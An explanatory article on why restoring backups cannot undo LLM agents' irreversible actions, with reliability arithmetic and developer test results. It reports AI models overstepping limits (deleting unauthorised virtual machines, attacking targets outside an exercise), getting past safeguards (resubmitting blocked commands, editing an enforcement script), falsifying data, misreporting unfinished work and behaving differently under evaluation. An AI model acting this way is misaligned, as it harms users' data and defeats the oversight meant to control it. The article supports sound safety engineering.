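# Language Models and Irreversible Actions: Why Restoring a System Does Not Undo Every Error

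## From a model's output to a lasting effect, and what a restore brings back

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. Companies now connect these models to customer databases, payment services, mail servers and cloud accounts, where the models can make changes. A mistake there can outlast the conversation in which it was made. An old defence against computer mistakes is to keep a copy of the system and restore it. This brings back only what the copy contains, so it cannot undo a payment that has reached another bank or an email that a customer has read.

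Database engineers described this limit around 1980, when they worried mainly about machines crashing. Language models raise a different worry because a model uses probabilities to produce its output, which ordinary software then carries out in full.

A small, hypothetical online shop has a support agent built on a language model. The agent has six tools, which let it read a customer record, edit a note, issue a refund, send an email, delete a customer, and replace an access key (the secret string one program uses to log in to another). The shop takes 20 orders an hour, day and night, and copies its database every night at 02:00.

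### How probabilities turn into an action

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, as *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) sets out. For an input x and an output y of three tokens:

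p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂)

Longer outputs add more factors, and the product shrinks faster than one might expect. Twenty tokens at 99% each give 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

The software can always pick the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding or "temperature zero". Or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token at 2% comes up about once in fifty draws. Random drawing is the obvious source of nondeterminism, which means that the same model can produce different output from the same input. Greedy decoding reduces nondeterminism but doesn't eliminate it. Rounding in the graphics processors that run the model can vary between runs, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this is enough to change the tokens.

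In everyday use, a model's output can vary little when the same request is repeated. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, asked two sizes of a widely used commercial model for the same action five times, and 94 to 96% of the repeated calls were identical. Identical calls can still be wrong, since a model that misreads a customer record may misread it the same way every time.

A model's action begins as text. The operator's software lists the available functions in the model's input, and the model can respond by writing a function name with values filled in, such as `delete_customer(id=4117)`. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) describes this interface as the most widespread way of giving a model tools. Nothing happens to customer 4117's record until a separate program, the harness, reads the text, recognises a tool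 call and runs it against the database. The harness then adds the result to the model's next input, and the model chooses again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus its harness.

When a model calls a function, the harness receives the call but not the probabilities behind it. Suppose the model gives `delete_customer` a probability of 51% and `edit_note` 49%, and the software picks `delete_customer`. The harness receives that name and the customer number, and it deletes the record as completely as it would have if the probability had been 99.9%.

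A harness must be able to read a call in order to run it. This stops some errors, but not a request to delete the wrong customer that is written in valid code. In tests by Ye and colleagues, an average of 3.4% of outputs on the combined task set were not valid code. They left these out of their analysis, reasoning that a call that cannot run cannot do irreversible damage.

A harness often can't check token probabilities before it acts, because the chat interfaces through which companies use the leading commercial models hide them, as Zhao and colleagues note. Operators who run an open model themselves can read these probabilities, which are a real but weak signal of whether a call is correct. Ye and colleagues scored tool calls from eight small open models by the likelihood of the whole sequence. If one picks a correct and an incorrect call at random, the correct one had the higher likelihood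 roughly 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Likelihood measures how expected a piece of text is, and *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* warns that a model may give high likelihood to output that is fluent and wrong. So a likelihood of 99.9% does not mean that a call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a mistake, and someone has to measure the error rate separately.

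A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an agent and has the same weaknesses, but its errors usually matter less. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a chatbot's failure informational because the reader can discard a wrong statement and nothing else has changed. They call an agent's failure operational because its actions persist after the conversation ends. Their examples include a deleted record, a submitted form, a sent message and a payment. The contrast is sound, but these actions differ in how easily they can be reversed. A deleted record may be restored the same afternoon if somebody kept a copy, but nobody can count on getting a message back from its recipient.

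### The vocabulary of saving and restoring

The *state* of a system is everything it has on record at a given moment. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), an early statement of the ideas behind modern databases, defines state as records and devices whose values can change. The shop's state includes customer 4117's address and the number of lamps in stock.

A *transaction* is a group of changes that either all happen or none do. When someone buys a lamp, the shop's database lowers the stock by one and adds an order. The database treats these changes as one unit so that a crash between them can't leave the stock reduced with no order recorded. The *commit* is the moment the transaction becomes final. Before the commit, the database can discard both changes, which Gray calls aborting. After the commit, both changes survive a crash, and only another transaction can alter them.

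A *backup* is a copy of data kept apart from the original for later use, like the shop's nightly copy. A *snapshot* records a system's state at one instant, such as the disk of a cloud machine at 14:30. It is often kept on the same storage as the system and can be lost along with it. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of an agent, its files or its machine that the agent can return to later. If the power fails after the shop's agent has answered 30 of 50 support requests, a checkpoint lets it continue from the thirty-first. To *restore* a system, or roll it back, is to return it to one of these earlier states, as when an engineer loads the 02:00 copy over the live database.

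Every restore has a *recovery boundary*, the line between what it puts back and what it leaves as it is. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve checkpoint systems for agents and found that the boundary runs in very different places:

- LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows, saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps. It leaves the files that the agent has edited alone.
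- Cline, a coding assistant, saves the project's files after each edit or terminal command. Programs that were running at the time are outside its boundary.
- E2B, a service that provides isolated machines for agents, saves the machine's whole filesystem and memory, including running programs.

All three companies could truthfully advertise "checkpoints", so the product names matter less than what a restore covers. Even the broadest checkpoint covers only the machine or the account. Remote services, mailboxes and payment systems are part of what Wu and colleagues call the outside world, and a restore generally does not change them.

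They also give a formula for what a restore produces. The restored system combines the saved parts as they were at the checkpoint, the unsaved parts in whatever condition they are in, and the outside world as it is at the moment of the restore. Even if each part is intact, the combination may never have existed before, and its parts may not be consistent with one another.

### What rollback cannot recall

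The classical account of this problem comes from research on networks of computers that crash. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives two examples: a printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has handed to a customer. The survey represents everything outside the system as a single participant that exchanges messages with the system but cannot roll back and takes no part in recovery.

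This leads to the *output commit problem*, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit in their survey to a 1985 paper by Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini. Suppose a bank's computer approves a withdrawal, the cash machine pays out, and the computer crashes before saving the withdrawal to disk. It restarts from a checkpoint in which the withdrawal never took place, so the customer has both the cash and the original balance. To prevent this, the system must not release an output until it has made sure that the state that produced it will survive any later crash. This delays the output, and Elnozahy and colleagues use the delay as one of two measures of a recovery method's overhead.

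Strom and Yemini's patent on their method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, granted in 1987, gives a printer as an example. Computer A handles an incoming message and in response sends a message to computer B, which then produces a document for the printer. B holds the document back because the message A received has not yet been saved to disk, although the message B received has. Every message carries a list of the earlier messages it depends on, and B compares this list with its record of what each computer has saved. Once every message on the list has been saved, B sends the document to the printer. If A crashes before then and the message it received is lost, the document depends on an event that is no longer part of the system's history, and B can discard it without printing it.

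The output commit rule guards against a system losing track of what it did, but it does not require the output to be correct. When an agent deletes the wrong customers, the request, the decision, the deletion and the text of the email can all be safely on disk. Under the rule, the system would then release the email, because the state behind it is fully recoverable. For agents, engineers can borrow the idea of holding an output back, but they need a different condition for releasing it.

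The patent also assumes that a component which starts from the same state and receives the same messages will do the same thing again. A language model may not, which causes further problems, such as duplicate payments, when an agent restarts. Zheng and colleagues place agents within this older literature. They write that restoring an agent's local state cannot undo what it has already done on external services, and they note that Google's documentation for its agent toolkit gives the same warning about the toolkit's rewind feature.

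Gray had already sorted actions by what a system can do about them afterwards. An *unprotected* action, such as writing to a temporary file, doesn't need to be undone. A *protected* action, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone if its transaction aborts; the database can do this because it keeps the old value in a log. A *real* action cannot be undone, so Gray's rule is that it must wait until the transaction commits. His examples are operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. He illustrates the difference with Theseus, who could retrace his steps out of the labyrinth by following a string but could not bring the Minotaur back to life.

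Gray counts commitment itself as a real action, so a deletion is protected only while its transaction is open, which may be a fraction of a second for a single record. After that, the remedy is what he calls a compensating transaction. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone pays an additional sum, and both payments stay in the books.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who holds the record. Gray describes a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels. The flight booking is an ordinary entry in the airline's database, so the travel agent cannot abort it once it has gone through and has to make a second request to cancel it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, similarly says that payments and messages often have no literal undo because the agent does not own them. Research on agents has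 so far paid little attention to rollback. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified offered any mechanism for it.

### The deletion at 15:00

At 15:00, an employee of the shop asks the agent to clear out old test accounts. The agent reads the customer records and mistakes 400 real customers for test accounts. For each one, it makes two tool calls, one to delete the record and one to send an email saying the account is closed. All 800 calls are well formed. The database commits every deletion, and every email reaches the customer's inbox. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the staff immediately notice and load the 02:00 backup over the live database.

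| | After the agent's calls | After the restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 customer records | missing | present, as they stood at 02:00 | came back |
| 260 orders placed since 02:00 | present | missing | lost by restoring |
| Customers' payments for those orders | taken | taken, with no order to match | never touched |
| 400 "account closed" emails | delivered | delivered | never touched |

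The 260 orders (13 hours at 20 an hour) disappeared because the staff replaced the whole database with a copy that predates them, not because the agent damaged them. Each was a committed transaction, which a database is supposed to keep through any failure. The loss grows with the age of the copy. If the staff had noticed at 17:00, the restore would have erased 300 orders, and just before the next backup it would have erased almost 480.

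Better recovery methods can avoid this part of the damage. Gray describes rebuilding a database from an old copy and a log of every change committed since. With such a log, the shop could start from the 02:00 copy, replay the logged changes up to 14:59 and keep all 260 orders. It would have to stop there because replaying the rest of the log would repeat the 400 deletions. A shop without a log could load the backup onto a spare machine and copy only the 400 missing records into the live database. This would also keep the orders, but it would lose any changes made to those 400 records after 02:00.

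Restoring even a copy of the database made one second before the deletion would leave the emails in mailboxes that other companies run. Elnozahy and colleagues cite Strom and Yemini's definition, by which a system has recovered correctly if its internal state is "consistent with the observable behavior of the system before the failure". By that standard the shop has not recovered, even with every record back in place, because its database shows 400 open accounts and the shop has told 400 people by email that their accounts are closed.

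A database backup also does not cover the agent's own memory. If nobody clears the conversation, the agent resumes with its conclusion that these 400 are test accounts. The restored database contains them again, so the agent may well delete them a second time. Rolling back the agent as well may not prevent this, because the same request and the same records can lead to the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. By its classification, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that a restore would replay. Nearly all the runs were attempts to answer research questions, with little opportunity to send or delete anything, so the figures are better evidence about recurring faults than about lasting effects.

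A separately described run gives a clearer example of lasting effects. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Restoring the agent's own state would not change the account's name back, but someone with access to the user directory could.

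The shop has no such access to its customers' inboxes. It can write to the 400 customers again to explain that their accounts are open after all. This is compensation in Gray's sense, a new action that offsets the first but leaves it in place. Some customers will have read the first message, and perhaps acted on it, before the second arrives.

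## Estimating how often a model will take a damaging action

The shop's 800 unwanted tool calls began with a single misreading of its customer records. Before giving an agent a tool like `delete_customer`, an operator needs a rough estimate of how often such a misreading will happen. The model's internal probabilities can't provide that estimate, so someone has to count mistakes, which is harder because a model's output varies.

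### Why output varies at temperature zero

Rounding in graphics processors can change a model's output even at temperature zero. The processors keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

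Rounding makes results vary between runs only when the processor adds numbers in a different order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced these changes to batching. A server saves time by processing requests from many customers together, and the processor splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The last digits of a probability therefore depend on how busy the server is.

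Rounding differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. They will not reverse a choice between `delete_customer` at 51% and `edit_note` at 49%, but they might at 50.0001% and 49.9999%. Once one token differs, the model computes everything after it from different text, so two runs can end up very different. Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

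They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, have since added similar modes. A business that rents a commercial model has to accept whatever arrangement the provider has chosen.

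Repeatable output helps an engineer reproduce a fault, and it matters again when an agent restarts, but it can still be wrong. It also doesn't show what the agent will do next week, when customers will word their requests differently. Even a fully repeatable model has an error rate, *p*, which is the share of the situations it will meet in which it does the wrong thing.

### How a small rate adds up

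If each call does damage with probability p, it does no damage with probability 1 − p. For n independent calls, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one damaging action is what remains:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the shop's agent makes 500 tool calls a day, the chance of at least one damaging action is 9.5% after two days (1,000 calls), about 63% after 20 days (10,000 calls) and 95% after 60 days (30,000 calls). The average over 20 days is one damaging action, but the chance of at least one is below 100% because some 20-day periods contain two or three and others contain none.

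The formula assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one call makes an error in the next no more likely. Calls by one model often break this assumption. When the agent mistook 400 customers for test accounts, it made one mistake and acted on it 400 times. Suppose its calls always came in blocks of 400 that were either all right or all wrong, and that one block in 10,000 was wrong. The average error rate per call would still be 1 in 10,000. But 10,000 calls would make only 25 blocks, so the chance of any damage would fall from 63% to 0.25%, although each bad block would harm 400 customers.

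An operator who knows only the average can't tell whether to expect frequent small losses or a rare large one. Whatever the pattern, the chance of at least one damaging action is never more than n × p.

Shared mistakes also weaken a common safeguard, in which a second copy of the model checks the first. Both copies have the same training and read the same customer record, so they can make the same mistakes. If each copy goes wrong once in 10,000 times, and the second repeats nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes, both go wrong together 9 times in 100,000, compared with 10 in 100,000 for one copy alone. If their mistakes were independent, both would go wrong together once in 100 million times.

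Real errors cluster in certain situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a test that illustrates this. Anthropic collected internal sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut off each session just before the destructive action and had Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, choose the next action.

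*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, reports that Mythos Preview made destructive choices 18 to 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 made them 40 to 48% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the gap between the models depends heavily on whose sessions supply the starting points. Both rates are below half but far above 1 in 10,000, so the situation made a destructive action much more likely, though not certain. A single p averages over many requests with almost no risk and a few where the risk may be one in four.

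### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 300 requests and finds no damaging action. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5%, a conventional threshold for calling a result unlikely, when p is about 1%. An agent that does damage once in a hundred requests would therefore pass the test about one time in twenty. For a test of n requests, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

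A short test can easily miss a rare action. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. The model falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the falsification rate is 0.015% for that task with that prompt.

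Whether such a ceiling on the error rate is low enough depends on how much harm one error does. Suppose the agent garbles a note once in 10,000 calls, and an employee needs ten minutes to retype it. At 500 calls a day, this happens about 18 times a year and takes about three hours a year to fix. Now suppose the shop had added a tool that can delete the database together with its only backup, that the agent wrongly does so at the same rate, and that losing both would close the business. The shop can close only once, so what matters is its chance of getting through the year without a single such error. That chance is 0.9999 to the power of 182,500, or about one in 84 million.

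Even if the agent were a hundred times more reliable, the shop would still have a 17% chance of closing within the year. The money saved on the agent's other calls couldn't make up for this, since the shop would no longer exist. For a loss that nobody can recover, an operator has to look at the chance of it happening at least once over the agent's working life, and that chance grows for as long as the agent keeps the tool.

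### The laboratories' own tests

Developers publish their own error rates, all measured on situations they picked. Many of these tests are deliberately hard, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. These rates are most useful for comparing models and for learning which kinds of mistake a model tends to make.

Anthropic's test for Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, tempts the model to do damage by giving it a half-finished task that is difficult to complete without side effects. The model is short of time and can't ask a person for guidance. A second model writes the results of the first model's tool calls, so no real system is at risk. A run counts as a failure if the model being tested takes a destructive action or gives up without properly looking for a safe alternative.

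*Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The 0.8% combines destructive runs (0.3%) and ineffective ones (0.5%), so the older models' figures shouldn't be read as rates of destruction. Some of their failures may have been runs in which the model gave up too soon without deleting anything.

The improvement did not continue with Mythos 5, a later model that Anthropic placed slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a figure from monitoring instead of a staged test. Certain unwanted actions, some involving disabled checks, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses by the model). That upper limit equals the 1 in 10,000 used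 in the worked example, but an unwanted action may not do lasting damage. Anthropic released the current models in November 2026 with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and operators can't assume that any of the earlier rates apply to them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which the model has to finish a coding task while someone else's changes appear in the same files. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1 for leaving those changes intact, lower than the 0.88 scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smallest model in the family scored 0.73. OpenAI gave the earlier models extra instructions to be careful but left these out for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the difference from GPT-5.5.

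OpenAI also found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rate stayed low. In one internal session, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol didn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to overeagerness to finish and partly to a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

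GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than Sol. OpenAI compared them on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had each model write a new one, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then graded the new turns for severity. The serious category covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags in this category (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

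These rates come from something close to real work, so it makes sense to put them into the formula. Over 1,000 tasks, Sol's rate gives a 74% chance of at least one serious flag. Astra's rate is about half as high, which is a real improvement, but it still gives a 47% chance. The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that the monitor's judgement is correct. It also counts flags that involve no lasting loss, such as one Astra received for reading messages on Slack, an office chat service, with a password-like token it had taken from a running program.

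Another OpenAI test is closer to the shop's situation. The model works in realistic office software for email, sales and project management, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes easy. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written policy on when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
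|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even with the policy, Astra still fails in the rows for payments and emails. A backup can often bring back a deleted record, but it can't recall a payment or an email that has already been sent. For a support agent that issues refunds and writes to customers, these rows therefore matter more than the bottom row, which covers deletions.

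The zeros are also open to some doubt, because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI expresses similar doubt about other tests in which Astra never failed. In the Codex simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding those cases did not shrink Astra's advantage, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research found such remarks in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence either way.

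A later model could be more likely to take a damaging action than an earlier one, so a version number is a poor guide to p. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its task. An estimate for the version released in November should start from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and not use Astra's September figures.

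### Acting when nothing needs doing

In the episode with the virtual machines, the model could not find what it had been told to delete, so it deleted something else. A careful employee would have gone back to ask. The model's behavior may be part of a wider tendency to act, which Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*.

The FixedBench benchmark consists of 200 real bug reports from open-source software, each paired with code in which the bug has already been fixed. The right response is to leave the program alone, though edits to tests and documentation don't count against the agent. Five models from early 2026 or shortly before, running in four harnesses, made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases, even though the latest entry in the project's history was the fix the report asked for.

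Reading through the records of the agents' work, Gloaguen and colleagues saw that many never tried to reproduce the bug before "fixing" it. Others established that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. Giving one model more time to reason made no significant difference. The wording of the request made a large one, as the share of cases in which two of the models correctly left the code alone shows:

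| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to check first didn't help one model and made the other worse. Stating that doing nothing would be an acceptable result did help. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because developers train coding agents on tasks that nearly always require a change.

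The better instruction, which allowed abstaining, also made the models skip more necessary fixes. On 150 tasks where an earlier attempt had fixed the bug only partly or wrongly, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71% of cases with the bare report and in 81% with the better instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77% to 94%. The models could not reliably tell working code from broken code, and the instruction mainly changed which kind of mistake they made.

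An unnecessary edit to a program is easy to reverse, so FixedBench measures a tendency, not a rate of damage. The models it tested are also several releases old. Still, the shop routinely gets stale requests. An employee may ask the agent to remove a duplicate account that a colleague removed yesterday. If the agent takes the request as proof that a duplicate exists, it will look for one. The shop should accept many needless refusals to avoid a mistaken deletion. It can easily add an instruction such as "if the account is not there, report that and stop."

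### What a written prohibition can do

A plain ban can greatly reduce how often a model takes a damaging action. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked internet targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules more explicitly prohibited this, it happened in 2 of 500 runs, according to OpenAI.

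That one change to the instructions reduced the violation rate thirtyfold, and any operator should make it. But at the remaining rate of 2 in 500, the chance of at least one violation reaches 63% after 250 runs. With only two violations observed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

Some violations still happen because a prohibition like "never delete a customer without a written request" is only text in the model's input. It lowers the probability that the model will write a `delete_customer` call, often by a great deal, but the tool remains available, and the harness will run the call without checking it against the prohibition. In an unusual conversation, the forbidden call can still be the most probable next step, perhaps because the model has mistaken an earlier message for the written request.

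A model may also break a rule it understands. In a subset of the AI Security Institute's runs, chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra discussed the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time but still often overstepped them.

Refusals given at the moment of action have the same weakness if they are only words. In Codex, a second model can review risky commands, block those it judges unsafe and tell the agent not to try anything similar. In 5% of test runs at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a refusal, mostly by submitting nearly the same command again. In 0.3%, it exploited gaps that the testers had left in the reviewer's configuration. Astra did neither. But when the obstacle was an error message or a content rule in the working environment, Astra looked for a workaround in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Most of these cases were low-stakes.

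A ban also covers only what its writer thought of. The owner of the three virtual machines had not prohibited touching the others, and few people would have thought to. If a model treats everything unmentioned as permitted, a longer list of bans helps only with the items on it. "Delete only the accounts whose numbers appear in this request" is a better instruction than a list of accounts to spare, because it also covers accounts nobody thought to list.

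Removing `delete_customer` from the harness reduces the rate of deletions through that tool to zero, whatever the conversation contains, because no program will carry out the call even if the model writes it. This holds only if the agent can't undo the restriction. In one of the flagged Codex runs, Astra ran into a safeguard that allowed software to go live only from the project's main version. It edited the script that enforced the rule to give itself an exception, then tried again.

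### Estimating p for one's own agent

Published rates can't replace measuring the actual agent, because p depends on the combination of model, instructions, tools and customers. The shop could measure p as follows.

1. **Define the error for each tool separately.** For `delete_customer` it might be "the harness deletes a customer who did not ask for it". A single rate over all six tools would consist mostly of harmless reads and would hide the deletions. The shop should also settle whether it is counting per call or per request and then stick to it.

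2. **Count the exposure.** The harness's log shows how often each tool runs. Suppose the shop handles 40 requests a month that could end in a deletion.

3. **Collect test requests, in two sets.** The first is a random sample of past requests, which is the only set that can give an estimate of p. The second consists of awkward cases: two customers with the same name, an account that no longer exists, a request that contradicts an earlier one. It is there to find failures, and its failure rate says little about ordinary days. Different requests are worth more than repeats. Since a model mostly repeats itself when given the same request, running ten requests 60 times each comes closer to ten observations than to 600.

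4. **Run them against a copy.** The model version, instructions and settings should match the live system exactly, with stand-ins for the payment and mail services so that nothing leaves the building. The copy should look real. Customers named "Test 1" and "Test 2" invite the model to treat the exercise as a test, or the customers as test accounts.

5. **Judge by what changed.** A short program can compare the copy's database and outgoing mail with the correct result. The agent's closing message is not good enough. Sol, for instance, sometimes reported coding work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

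6. **Work out the ceiling.** With no failures in n different requests, the upper limit on p is about 3/n. With one failure it is about 4.7/n, and with two about 6.3/n. If several failures stem from the same misreading, the shop should record them as one event and note how many customers it touched.

7. **Repeat after every change.** A new model version, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can each move p in either direction, and old results then describe an agent that no longer exists. Live requests that someone has checked can be added to the count as long as nothing has changed.

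Suppose the shop tests 600 different deletion requests and finds no errors. The ceiling on p is then 0.5%. At 40 requests a month, the shop can't rule out an 18% chance of at least one wrongful deletion in the first month, or a 91% chance within a year. The true risk may be far lower, but 600 tests are too few to establish that.

To lower the upper bound on the chance of a damaging error to 1% per year, the shop would need to test the model on about 144,000 different requests without an error, which is as many as its customers would make in 300 years at the current rate. For the note-editing tool, 600 tests without an error may be enough, since an employee can fix a bad edit in minutes. For an action that the shop could never reverse, no test it can realistically run will show that the risk is low enough.

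## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

The shop can't run enough tests to trust an agent with an irreversible action, so it needs to know which calls to its six tools can't be undone. The tools' names are a poor guide because, depending on the shop's setup, deleting a customer can be easier to undo than editing a note.

### Damage that survives a restore

Disclosing information is the clearest example of an action that can't be undone. If the agent emails one customer's order history to another, the shop can delete the message from its outbox and ask the recipient to delete it too, but the recipient will still know what it said.

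A sender loses control of money and goods once they reach someone else. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that has €1,500 to spend on a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent calls off the trip. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the €900 is lost even though neither booking was wrong on its own.

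Data can be permanently lost if every backup is older than the data. Suppose an employee writes a long note on a customer's record at 10:00 and the agent overwrites it at 15:00. The 02:00 backup has only the previous day's version of the record.

The restore may destroy later work, as it did when the staff loaded the 02:00 copy and lost 260 orders. This can also happen within a single file or field if somebody changes it between the mistake and the repair.

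A backup can't restore lost time. If the agent's mistake takes the checkout offline for 45 minutes, the shop misses about 15 orders, which aren't in any backup because customers never placed them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) leaves time out of its theory of how agents should roll back, because time already spent can't affect the choice of where to roll back to. That makes sense after a mistake, but an operator deciding beforehand whether to give the agent a tool still has to count the possible downtime.

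A restore can make matters worse when the agent has changed access or credentials. Suppose the agent replaces the key that the shop's software uses to log in to its payment service, and the service stops accepting the old key. If the staff then restore last night's database, the software gets the old key back and can't log in. The restore may also erase the shop's only record of the new key. If the agent instead gives someone access by mistake, the shop can revoke it but can't take back whatever that person copied in the meantime.

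People also act on what they read. If the agent puts a wrong address in a customer's note and the warehouse posts a parcel there, correcting the note doesn't bring the parcel back. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. In another example, one branch of an agent's work reserves a room, another sends invitations naming it, and the agent then cancels the reservation. Even if the agent could take the invitations back, the guests would already have received the wrong information.

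### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five reversibility classes for tool calls. Each class describes what recovery would take after a call that worked exactly as requested, not after a tool malfunction.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading a record |
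| R1 | Restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving the old version |
| R2 | Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost, leading to a state the operator accepts as equivalent | Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fixed fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking an account that only an administrator can unlock |
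| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Publishing a customer's address |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose the shop keeps a log of every old and new delivery address. The log meets the first condition, but the agent may lack permission to change an address back, and a courier may already have driven to the new one.

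Under the second condition, an action's class depends on who takes it. A database administrator who can load a backup may be able to reverse a deletion without help, while an agent that has to ask the administrator can't.

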